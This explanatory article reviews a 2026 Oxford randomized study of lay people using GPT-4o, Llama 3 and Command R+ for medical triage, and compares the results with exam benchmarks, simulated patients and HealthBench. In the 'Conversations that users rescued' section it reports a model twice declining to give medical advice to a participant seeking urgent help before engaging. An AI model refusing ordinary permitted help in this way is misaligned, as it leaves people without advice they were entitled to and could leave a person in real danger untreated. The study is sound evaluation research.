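# The Oxford randomized study of chatbots as medical assistants for the public

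## The question and the design of the experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. People who consulted an AI chatbot about a medical case named a relevant condition less often than people who used whatever they would normally use at home, and they chose the right level of care no more often. When the same AI models were given the full case directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for the people who used them.

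A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. A chatbot is an LLM with a chat interface. Developers usually compare LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The most widely used benchmark in medicine is MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A score of about 60% is a pass. OpenAI's GPT-4 could already answer 90% of US licensing questions correctly in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*.

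Exam questions are complete and well written, but someone with a stomach ache rarely describes it that way. Adam Mahdi, the Oxford Internet Institute professor who led the work, suspected that such questions were a poor guide to how chatbots would serve real patients. "Medicine is messy, is incomplete; it's stochastic," he told The New York Times, in an article that The Star reprinted as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*.

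Bean and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which AI gave doctors little or no benefit. In Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and in Brodeur and colleagues (2024), physicians diagnosed only marginally better with an LLM. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who had its help. If trained clinicians gain so little from a capable system, there is little reason to assume that lay people will gain more.

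Many people already ask chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. These are roughly the two tasks that the Oxford team set. Use is more common among adults under 30 (44%) than among those 65 and over (17%). Nearly all users find the information at least somewhat helpful, but these ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because a person who accepts a chatbot's explanation of a headache may never learn whether it was right. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical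 questions stump AI chatbots*.

Health services are also interested in chatbots. Bean and colleagues cite documents from the UK government and NHS England, which runs England's National Health Service, for the idea of a "new front door" to health care, in which patients would consult a chatbot first. This might widen access to medical knowledge and ease the load on overstretched services. Some medical experts worry about who would oversee the advice and be liable for it, while others see a benefit in supporting people outside the clinic. The approach would be useful only if patients came away knowing roughly what might be wrong and where to go next, and the experiment measured both.

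### The scenarios and the answer key

The team wrote ten scenarios about invented patients, and participants were to treat the patient's case as their own. The team used clinical summaries from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, the UK body that issues medical guidelines, and chose common conditions with symptoms they could describe without technical terms. The mildest were the common cold, allergic rhinitis (such as hay fever) and tinnitus. Others were anemia, gallstones, pneumonia, ulcerative colitis and renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone. Two were emergencies involving blood vessels: pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain.

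Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed that a trained professional would see one best disposition, the study's term for the level of care chosen. The study used their unanimous choice as the correct answer. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then read the scenarios and listed the diagnoses that could explain the symptoms, along with "red-flag" conditions, which are serious diagnoses a doctor should consider. Bean and colleagues merged the four lists, so a diagnosis counted as relevant even if only one doctor listed it. Every merged list included the condition the scenario was based on. The seven doctors were five general practitioners (GPs) and two intensive care specialists, with an average of 24 years of practice.

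Each scenario had three parts covering the symptoms and how they began, the patient's daily life, and the medical history, including smoking, drinking and diet. The writers included more detail than the case required so that participants would have to decide what mattered, as patients do. The scenarios were new, so they could not have been in any model's training data.

### Participants and models

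Bean and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and paid each of them £2.25. Participants had to live in the UK, speak English and be over 18, and the team sampled so that each group would resemble the UK population. Data collection ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024. Prolific also supported the project financially, but Bean and colleagues state that funders had no role in the design or the analysis.

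Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four arms, with 340 people using GPT-4o, 343 using Llama 3, 314 using Command R+ and 301 in the control group. Each arm produced 600 responses, with at most two per person, each on a different scenario. The significance tests treat these responses as independent, even though most people gave two. If people who did well on one scenario also tended to do well on the other, the true margins of error are somewhat wider than the published ones.

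The study used three models, chosen to reflect different ways the public might encounter them. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest user base. Meta's Llama 3 has open weights, so anyone can download and adapt it, and this made it a likely foundation for specialized medical products. Cohere's Command R+ searches the internet before it answers, which might make it more reliable.

Participants typed into a chat window on Dynabench, a research platform, which sent their messages to the models through programming interfaces run by OpenAI (for GPT-4o), Cohere (for Command R+) and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models (for Llama 3). Press reports that the team "tested ChatGPT" are therefore imprecise, because the GPT-4o results apply to the model as it stood in 2024, without any instructions or features OpenAI added to it in ChatGPT. Participants did not know which of the three models they were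 using. They had to send at least one message per scenario and could send as many as they liked.

The control group could use any source they would ordinarily use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, most often the NHS website, so the chatbots were compared with a decent alternative. Some participants used sources outside their instructions, but in a survey afterwards, the control group reported relying on LLMs much less, and on search much more, than the others did. Bean and colleagues analyzed everyone in their assigned arm, so the comparison measures the effect of *telling* people to use an LLM. AI summaries at the top of search results were still rare at the time, but a control group recruited today would probably see one on its first search.

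### Two questions and how the team scored them

Both questions stayed on the screen while participants worked. The first was "What healthcare service do you need?", with five options based on the ways people access NHS care.

| Disposition | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|
| Self-care | The patient can manage without expert help |
| Routine GP appointment | The patient needs medical advice, but not urgently |
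| Urgent primary care | A professional should see the patient soon; no hospital treatment needed |
| Accident and emergency (A&E) | The patient needs hospital treatment |
| Ambulance | Treatment has to begin on the way to the hospital |

Only the option the three doctors had agreed on counted as correct, so a random guess would be right one time in five. The team also recorded whether each wrong answer overstated or understated the urgency, because sending someone with a cold to A&E has very different consequences from keeping someone with a clot at home.

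The second, free-text question asked participants to explain their choice and name "all specific medical conditions" they considered relevant. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. A program compared the answers with the list, accepting differences of up to 20% of the characters to allow for misspellings and variant names. The team had chosen that threshold using 200 hand-scored answers, on which it produced two false matches and two misses.

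This second test is the more lenient of the two, since a participant who listed many conditions would almost certainly pass. But participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and most in effect relied on a single diagnosis. They also rated how confident they were.

In the headache scenario, for example, the participant reads that he is a 20-year-old electrical engineering student who suddenly developed a very severe headache at the cinema with friends on a Friday night. According to a longer excerpt in VentureBeat, it hurts him to look down, and he also drinks regularly, shares an apartment with six friends and has just finished stressful exams. The pain on looking down matters, while the other details suggest a harmless cause such as a hangover or tension. He has no long-term illness and no family history of any. The underlying condition is subarachnoid hemorrhage, which Science News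 describes as a kind of stroke that spills blood into the space between the brain and the tissues covering it. The doctors' list also includes meningitis and cluster headache.

In a diagram of the design, Bean and colleagues show a possible outcome in which the participant tells the model that his head really hurts, the model suggests meningitis, and he chooses urgent primary care because the symptoms "could mean meningitis". His answer scores on conditions because meningitis is on the list, even though the patient does not have it. It fails on disposition because the correct advice in this case is emergency care. Someone who went to A&E with no idea of the cause would have done what the patient most needed, but would score nothing on conditions.

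### The plan and the departures from it

Bean and colleagues preregistered the human experiment, filing the design, data collection strategy and analysis plan in advance. This makes it harder for researchers to pick the best-looking analysis after seeing the data. Based on three small earlier pilots, they settled the instructions and chose to address the reader as "you" instead of describing a third person.

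The researchers departed from their plan in a few places, all of which they disclose. A technical fault left some participants in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 arms without replies, and the team replaced 98 people. It replaced another 13 because a software error on Prolific had let them into more than one arm. After these disruptions, the team changed its stopping rule. It had planned to recruit exactly 300 people per arm, with two responses each, but instead collected responses until every arm had 600, so the arms differ in size.

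None of this probably produced the main result. The fault depended on the state of the servers, not on how well participants were doing, and it did not affect the Command R+ arm, whose users also named fewer relevant conditions than the control group. Dropouts could be a greater concern, since frustrated users might leave one arm more than another. But of the 493 people who began and did not finish, 392 had seen only the opening survey. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly across the arms, from 20 in the control group to 30 with Llama 3.

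The last departure matters more for interpreting the headline result, because the team added all the tests without human users after preregistration, to help make sense of what the participants had done. To test the models alone, they gave each LLM the full scenario text and the study's questions, 60 times per scenario. They asked the two questions separately because the models tended to break the multiple-choice format when given both at once. So the comparison between chatbot users and the control group was preregistered, but the more striking contrast, between the models alone and the people using them, was not. This is a modest weakness, since the procedure is simple and anyone can check the figure using the public data and code.

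A preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, came out in April 2025, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* still uses the preprint's title for the paper. Nature Medicine received the manuscript that May, accepted it in October and published it on 9 February 2026, about sixteen months after the last participant had finished. Newer models were already in use by then.

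### Does an invented illness distort the result?

Ethan Goh, who leads the AI Research and Science Evaluation Network at Stanford University, objected in The Star that people asking about a made-up case may not talk to a chatbot as they would about their own health. This could make chatbots look worse than they are. A person with gallstones can feel where the pain is and check again when the chatbot asks, whereas a participant has to find the location in a paragraph and think to mention it. Participants, who were paid £2.25, also had little at stake in the answer.

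The experiment could also have made the task easier than it is for real patients. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina's Renaissance Computing Institute, told VentureBeat that a person in blinding pain would not write great prompts either. Real patients leave things out because they do not know what is relevant, and some lie out of embarrassment. The participants were calm and had the whole history in front of them in clear sentences.

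Bean and colleagues chose scenarios mainly to limit the risk to participants, so nobody was harmed when a model mistook a brain hemorrhage for a migraine. Scenarios also gave every arm comparable cases and let the researchers study communication apart from the fear and urgency of a real emergency. The team recommends moving to more realistic conditions once LLMs succeed on scenarios. That order makes sense if scenarios are the easier test, which Goh's objection puts in doubt.

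The objection that the cases were artificial casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between arms. Control participants worked from the same invented cases for the same money, so artificiality can explain their lead only if it hinders people using a chatbot more than people searching. It might, because a few keywords are often enough to find the right NHS page, while a chatbot's advice depends on how fully the user describes the case, and people without symptoms of their own may not bother to describe it fully. To find out, researchers would have to run the comparison with people who are asking about their own symptoms.

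## What participants got right, and where information was lost

Bean and colleagues found that chatbot users were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, whichever of the three models they used. The control group's odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times those of all chatbot users combined (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

An odds ratio compares odds, which are successes divided by failures, rather than percentages. In the study, about 34 of every 100 answers from chatbot users named a relevant condition, so their odds were 34 to 66, or about 0.52. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high, or about 0.91, which corresponds to 0.91/1.91, or about 48 answers in 100. The control group's success rate was therefore about 14 percentage points higher than the chatbot users' rate, or about 1.4 times as high. Even with search engines and the NHS website,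 about half of the control group's answers named no condition on the doctors' list.

The control group also did better on red-flag conditions, by a factor of 1.57 (1.28 to 1.92), so its lead did not come only from naming harmless explanations.

Most people answered twice, but that can't account for the gap. Even if each person's two answers were always both right or both wrong, the confidence interval around 1.76 would widen only to roughly 1.3 to 2.3, which still excludes 1, the value for no difference. The choice of cases is a larger source of uncertainty, and the interval does not cover it. The study used only ten scenarios, and another set of illnesses might have produced a noticeably larger or smaller gap.

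Users' approval was a poor guide to how much the chatbot had helped them. GPT-4o users did worse than the control group at naming conditions, but in the survey afterwards they were more willing to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Choosing the level of care

None of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group on disposition. Across all four arms, 43.0% of answers were correct, about twice the rate expected from guessing. With 600 answers per arm, each comparison has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way, so the chatbots could have slightly improved or worsened accuracy without producing a statistically significant difference.

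All four groups tended to under-triage, choosing less urgent care than the case needed. Bean and colleagues also looked for over-triage, because developers may have an incentive to make chatbots overcautious, which could overload health services with unnecessary visits. They found little sign of it. A randomly chosen GPT-4o user's answer would be more urgent than a randomly chosen control participant's 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. The team did not treat this difference as significant.

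The models themselves were much weaker at choosing a disposition than at naming conditions. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the correct disposition 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%, an average of 56.3%. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patient-AI interactions at Mass General Brigham, gave a likely reason in a New York Times article reprinted by The Star. She said models learn mostly from medical textbooks and case reports, and get far less exposure to the free-form decisions that doctors learn to make through experience.

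A popular summary of the experiment, that the chatbot had the answer and the user failed to get it, fits the results for conditions better than those for dispositions. Mahdi told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge" but that people struggle to get useful advice from it. The models alone outscored their users by about 60 percentage points on conditions, but by only about 12 on dispositions. A user who copied the model's disposition every time would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten, and Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than the people who used it. Better communication could therefore have improved people's decisions about where to go only modestly, unless the models' assessments of urgency had also improved.

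### From the full case to the final answer

To find out where the relevant conditions were lost, Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every condition the chatbot mentioned in each conversation, then compared these conditions with the doctors' list.

| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Chatbot mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer from users (95% interval) |
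|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | n/a | n/a | 0.55–0.67 |

On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell from 94.9% for the models alone to about 69% in conversations with users, and then to less than 34.5% in users' final answers. The larger drop was between the conversation and the final answer. In about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer did not include one.

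Command R+ was the weakest of the three models when tested without users, yet it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions. Each conversation figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the order of the models in conversation is uncertain. But a developer who chose a model by its score on the full scenarios would have picked Llama 3, and the users' results don't suggest that this would have helped them.

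One weakness of the intermediate measure is that GPT-4o was told to list any condition in the chatbot's reply. If a chatbot mentioned meningitis only to call it unlikely, this may have counted as a relevant suggestion. A user who then left meningitis out of the final answer would have been following the chatbot's advice rather than ignoring it.

### What users left out

The first drop, from the models alone to the conversations, suggests that the chatbots often lacked facts from the scenario. The team checked this by reading 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. For each, they recorded whether the user had given enough information at the start and by the end, how accurate the model's suggestions were, and whether the user followed its recommendation.

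In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In the other nine, the user never added any.

In one of the incomplete conversations, a participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant had not said where the pain was or how often it came, although the scenario gave both details. Either could have pointed to gallstones.

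The sample is small. If the 30 conversations were a random sample of them all, 16 incomplete openings would be compatible with a true share between about 36% and 70%. One transcript per combination of model and scenario is also too few to compare models or scenarios. The New York Times article attributes about half of the mistakes to user error, but the closest figure in the paper is this 16 out of 30, which counts incomplete first messages, not mistakes. Some conversations may have ended well despite an incomplete first message, or badly despite a complete one.

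The models also made errors. Twice, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two other conversations, a model focused almost entirely on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In one conversation, a model recommended that a participant in the UK call an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number.

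The way users phrased their questions could also narrow the reply. Several asked mainly closed questions, such as whether the problem might be related to stress. A chatbot can answer that question correctly without mentioning the actual illness. One participant deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later.

### Two descriptions of the same headache

In the best-known pair of transcripts, two participants described the subarachnoid hemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, painkillers, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted. The other participant wrote, "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever," repeated that it had come on suddenly, and mentioned the stiff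 neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told this person to seek emergency care because the cause could be meningitis or a brain hemorrhage.

Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistent responses to very similar messages. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The New York Times. But only the second participant said that the headache was sudden. As the biostatistician Thomas Lumley notes in a blog post, *Medical chatbots* (2026), both the abrupt start and the stiff neck point to a dangerous cause. A model should give more urgent advice when a user reports a sudden onset.

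GPT-4o's reply to the first participant was still bad. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is worrying even without the word "suddenly", and GPT-4o named meningitis as soon as the other participant added that word. It could also have asked how the headache began. Lumley points out that learning which questions to ask a layperson is an important part of a doctor's training, and he sees no reason in principle why a program couldn't learn this too. Bean similarly says in the New York Times article that the burden of writing the perfect question should not necessarily fall on users.

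Two conversations aren't enough to show how much the wording mattered. LLM output usually involves some randomness, so the same message can produce different replies. To separate the effect of "suddenly" from chance, someone would have to send each message many times, then send the first one again with only that word added.

*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the models asked too few questions. Two experts rated 12 conversations from the Oxford study, using an instrument designed for selecting medical students. These were the longest conversations from two scenarios, half with a correct disposition and half with a wrong one. The models were mostly polite but did poorly on structuring, which includes getting the essential facts and organizing the conversation around them. The raters rarely saw a model ask targeted questions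 at the right time. No doctors held the same conversations for comparison, and the longest chats may be the ones that had gone wrong, though they also gave the models the most opportunities to ask questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with real patients, in which models were more accurate when they interviewed the user first.

A model could miss a likely condition even after asking questions. In one of the 12 conversations, a participant reported stomach pain, and the model asked about food and stress before offering any explanation. The participant replied that the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow big meals. These details are useful clues to gallstones, but the model suggested indigestion or bloating and recommended smaller meals and a walk. It mentioned seeing a doctor only when the participant asked whether to do so.

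### Conversations that users rescued

Some participants corrected a model's mistakes. In a conversation about renal colic, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the correct conclusion.

Amelung and colleagues give another example, in which the participant played a new mother who was exhausted and out of breath. The participant first asked for urgent medical help. The model replied that it could not give medical advice, and when the participant asked again, it recommended consulting a professional. After the participant described the symptoms, it brought up angina and heart attack. The participant then added that she had nearly fainted, that she looked pale and that a friend suspected postnatal depression, and asked for all the conditions that could explain this. The model's next list included anemia. Getting to that answer depended on the participant's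 persistence, the additional facts and the open question. A person who was really exhausted and faint might have given up after the second refusal.

### Choosing among the suggestions

The larger drop came after a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Rebecca Payne, a GP and the study's clinical lead, told The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, that she was surprised at how badly the chatbots did with patients. The right diagnosis often came up at some point, but by the end the user was no longer considering it.

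The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. They therefore picked relevant suggestions only slightly more often than they would have by choosing at random from the chatbot's list.

An average conversation contained 2.21 suggested conditions, of which 34.0%, or about 0.75, were relevant. A user who kept 1.33 of the 2.21 at random would keep about 60% of them, including about 0.45 relevant ones. This is close to the number of relevant conditions that users of the three models actually listed. The loss can therefore be explained by users dropping some suggestions without being able to tell which ones to keep, even if they did not distrust the correct ones in particular.

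Some reasons for this appear in the transcripts. The chatbots mixed good and bad suggestions, and often left users to work out which were likely. In one conversation that Amelung and colleagues print, a model first described abdominal pain and vomiting as likely to be short-lived, then, after one more message, as a cause for concern, without explaining the change. When the participant asked how urgent the problem was, the model replied that it could not find any relevant information, and it gave much the same reply when asked again. With so little information, people may judge by tone. Two participants in the 30 transcripts seemed to treat the model as they would a person, and one justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

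List length also affects the comparison between the models alone and their users, because an answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition. If each condition listed had an independent 34% chance of being relevant, a list of one would be correct 34% of the time, a list of two 56%, and a list of six 92%. An LLM asked for all relevant conditions can easily list six, whereas participants listed an average of 1.33. Some of the gap between the models' 94.9% and the users' 34.5% may reflect how many conditions each listed rather than how accurate those conditions were. Scoring only the first condition in each answer would be a fairer test.

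This objection is weaker against the comparison with the control group, because people in all four arms answered the same question in the same box. It also only partly explains the drop in the conversations, because a chatbot that has too little information about a case will tend to suggest the wrong things however many it lists.

### Do people leave things out when the symptoms are their own?

Participants may have described the symptoms carelessly because they did not have the illness. Logs of real conversations are one way to check whether people also leave out details when they describe their own illnesses.

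Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, assembled HealthChat-11K, a collection of about 11,000 English-language health conversations from two public sets of chatbot logs. Some people asked for a diagnosis or treatment first and disclosed important history only later. One person asked how to lower a lab value, and later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on. The conversations also included closed questions like those in the Oxford transcripts. About 23% of the messages about treatment were leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work for the person's condition.

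The logs show that people also omit information outside role-play, but not how often. In 55% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so added no details later, but many of these messages were questions that need no personal details, such as what a vasectomy is. The logs also contain only what people typed, so if someone never mentions a stiff neck, researchers can't tell whether they had one. The Oxford team could identify omissions because it had written the cases, which is an advantage of using invented patients.

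Complete chat histories avoid part of this problem. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 of them, the same user's earlier conversations contained relevant personal facts, such as a chronic illness or a medication. An LLM judge rated ChatGPT's replies twice, once without those facts and once with them. About a quarter of the conversations in the low-risk group moved to the high-risk group when those facts were included.

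Advice on exercise changed the most, since a workout that is harmless for most people can be dangerous after surgery. People asking about fitness may not think to mention an old operation again. An LLM, not doctors, produced the ratings, which measure risk rather than harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also note that in the high-risk cases they examined, the necessary facts were usually somewhere in the user's history, sometimes in the same conversation. In those cases, ChatGPT had failed to use information the user had already provided.

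The most direct evidence on people with symptoms comes from an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. The researchers led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the report. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), reports for the supposed chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency, including among participants who had the symptoms at the time. These reports averaged 229 characters, compared with 256 for those meant for a doctor. Moritz Reis, who led the study with Wilfried Kunde, suggests that people may unconsciously hold back details from a machine they don't trust to see what is particular about their case. The findings make it less likely that the omissions in Oxford came only from role-play, although a difference of 27 characters is far too small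 to explain a drop from 95% to 69% by itself.

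## What exam questions, simulated patients and HealthBench can predict

In the Oxford study, facts and diagnoses were lost in the exchange between the user and the chatbot. Developers often check medical models with tests that leave out some or all of that exchange. Bean and colleagues compared their participants' results with two kinds of test, MedQA questions and simulated patients. They did not test HealthBench, the benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, so any conclusion about it has to be inferred from its design.

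A test can be useful even if its scores are too high. If it overstated users' success by 30 points every time, a developer could subtract 30. A test that only showed which cases were likely to go badly would also be useful.

### Exam questions

For the MedQA comparison, the team selected 236 questions that mentioned a condition on the doctors' lists, including 40 each for pneumonia and anemia but only ten for subarachnoid hemorrhage and six for tinnitus. The team gave each model five examples of the format before it answered. Each MedQA question includes the whole case and a set of possible answers, so no patient has to decide what to mention, and nobody has to act on the reply.

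Bean and colleagues compared each model's MedQA score for a scenario with its users' scores on conditions and on disposition. The MedQA score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons (three models, ten scenarios and two user scores), and all four exceptions involved disposition. In several cases, the MedQA score was above 80% and the user score was below 20%.

The figure of 56 out of 60 is less informative than it looks, because picking an answer from a list is easier than coming up with a diagnosis. A bigger problem is that the MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' scores, so a developer could not have used the MedQA scores to find the scenarios in which people would struggle.

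Some of that mismatch may be noise. One more correct answer on tinnitus would raise a model's score by 17 points, and a question that mentions gallstones may be about treating them rather than recognizing them. The study also tested only three models, too few to show whether models with higher exam scores generally serve users better.

### Simulated patients

A simulated patient is an LLM instructed to play the patient in a conversation with the model under test. This lets researchers include the conversation that MedQA leaves out, without recruiting anyone. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o as the patient for all three models. They gave it the scenario and the two questions, and told it that it had no medical knowledge and should write reasonably short messages in lay language. The simulated patient consulted the model under test, then answered the questions. The team ran each scenario ten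 times with each model, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the correct disposition 57.3% of the time, better than the human participants on both. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs got the disposition right or all ten got it wrong, whereas human participants with the same scenario and model differed in their answers.

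To see whether the same scenarios were hard for simulated patients and people, the team fitted a line to each model's scenario averages. A slope of 1 would mean that people did ten points better on a scenario when simulated patients did, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated score did not help predict the human one.

For disposition, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. Since nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, GPT-4o's slope means that its users chose correctly about 33 percentage points more often in scenarios that the simulated patients always got right than in those they always got wrong. A difference of that size would be of some use to a developer, though Bean and colleagues call the relationship weak. A slope near 1 was unlikely because human averages rarely range from 0% to 100%. But with margins of error between 0.25 and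 0.38, only GPT-4o's slope was clearly above zero.

For conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not predict where people would fail. The margins were also wide, up to 0.51 for Command R+, and a modest relationship could easily go undetected with only ten scenarios.

The simulation also suggests that people were not the only source of the problem. Simulated patients scored 60.7% on conditions, compared with 94.9% for the models alone, so much of the accuracy was lost even with no human in the conversation. Part of that loss may come from the simulated patients being told to write short, simple messages, and part from the models not asking for the rest of the case. There was no such loss on disposition, where the models alone scored 56.3%.

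These results apply to one simulator with one short set of instructions. A researcher could build a simulated patient that forgets to mention where the pain is, or stops reading after two paragraphs, as often as real users do. The researcher would then need to check it against real users. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that simulated users typically need separate validation.

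Developers already test models with simulated conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, scored by the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. These tests can expose faults that appear only late in a long conversation, but they do not measure what a person would do after reading the messages.

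### How HealthBench works

OpenAI created HealthBench to test models on more than exam questions. Arora and colleagues developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries and published it in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, about ten per conversation (Zheng, Li and colleagues, *ClinConsensus*, 2026). According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had specified, and physicians then wrote criteria for each one.

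Each conversation ends with a message from the user. The model under test writes the next reply, and another LLM (GPT-4.1 in the original version) decides whether the reply meets each criterion. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something a good reply would do, and as little as −10 if it describes something harmful or unhelpful. The score for one conversation is:

*points for all the criteria the reply meets ÷ total of the positive points available*

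The invented rubric below illustrates this with a user who reports a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light, but doesn't say how the headache began.

| Criterion (invented) | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to seek emergency care | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Asks how the headache began | +7 | Not met | Not met |
| Explains why a stiff neck matters | +5 | Not met | Met |
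| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Suggests resting at home first | −8 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | 25 available | −5/25 = −0.20 | 18/25 = 0.72 |

The overall score is the average across all conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Scores for single conversations are not limited, so a model that scored −0.20 on this one and 0.72 on another would average 0.26. A dangerous reply can therefore cancel out part of a good one, but a model that gives some dangerous replies can still reach a respectable average.

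### Would HealthBench have given a warning?

HealthBench appeared seven months after the last Oxford participant had finished. The study alone can't show whether HealthBench scores would have matched the users' results, but there are reasons to expect them to be a better predictor than MedQA scores. The model has to write an open reply, as it would for a real user, and can earn points for context-seeking, or asking for missing information. OpenAI considers recognizing when more context is needed to be part of a good health answer, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. The Oxford transcripts suggest that recognizing this need was one of the models' main weaknesses.

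GPT-4o scored only about 32% on HealthBench in Arora and colleagues' results, whereas its exam scores made it look close to expert level. A developer who looked at HealthBench would have had much less reason to think GPT-4o was ready to advise the public.

However, 32% is hard to interpret, because a rubric can list far more than any sensible reply would include. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write answers for 285 cases in their Chinese benchmark, and other physicians scored them against 30 criteria per case. The answers met 34% of the criteria on average. This suggests that a low rubric score doesn't necessarily mean an answer is poor, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o was as good as a doctor, because the two benchmarks differ in their cases and scoring.

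Zheng and colleagues also object to averaging, because a reply can earn points for good features while leaving out an essential safety check. In the invented rubric, a reply that did everything except recommend emergency care would score 15/25, or 0.60. Zheng and colleagues propose giving no credit until a reply meets at least ten of their 30 criteria. But their criteria all have equal weight, so a reply could pass that threshold and still omit the most important one.

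HealthBench may not predict users' results, mainly because its conversations are fixed. If a model asks how a user's headache began, it earns the points and the test ends. The test doesn't include the user's reply, so it can't show whether the user would answer "suddenly", ignore the question or misunderstand it, or whether the model would use the answer.

HealthBench also has no user who reads the reply and decides what to do. Users in the Oxford study often left out relevant conditions that a chatbot had mentioned. A reply could earn points on HealthBench for naming meningitis somewhere in a long list, whether or not a reader would notice it.

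OpenAI acknowledges that longer replies have more chances to meet positive criteria. It now subtracts 2.99 points (out of 100) from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters by which replies exceed 2,000, and adds a corresponding amount for shorter ones. This reduces the incentive to pad, but it doesn't measure whether a person understood the shorter reply.

Some newer benchmarks assess more than one reply. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) includes a rubric for the quality of a whole conversation between a patient and a health assistant, with the lowest score for replies so wordy that they obscure key information. This rubric comes closer to measuring what went wrong in the Oxford study, but a worried patient may not find a reply clear even if a grader does.

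### What the latest scores mean

Models now score so highly on MedQA that it leaves little room to tell them apart. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026) compared three general-purpose models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the results. On 500 MedQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.4%, GPT-5.2 94.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 90.2%. On 500 HealthBench items, GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100, Gemini 79.3, Claude 77 and the two clinical products just over 60.

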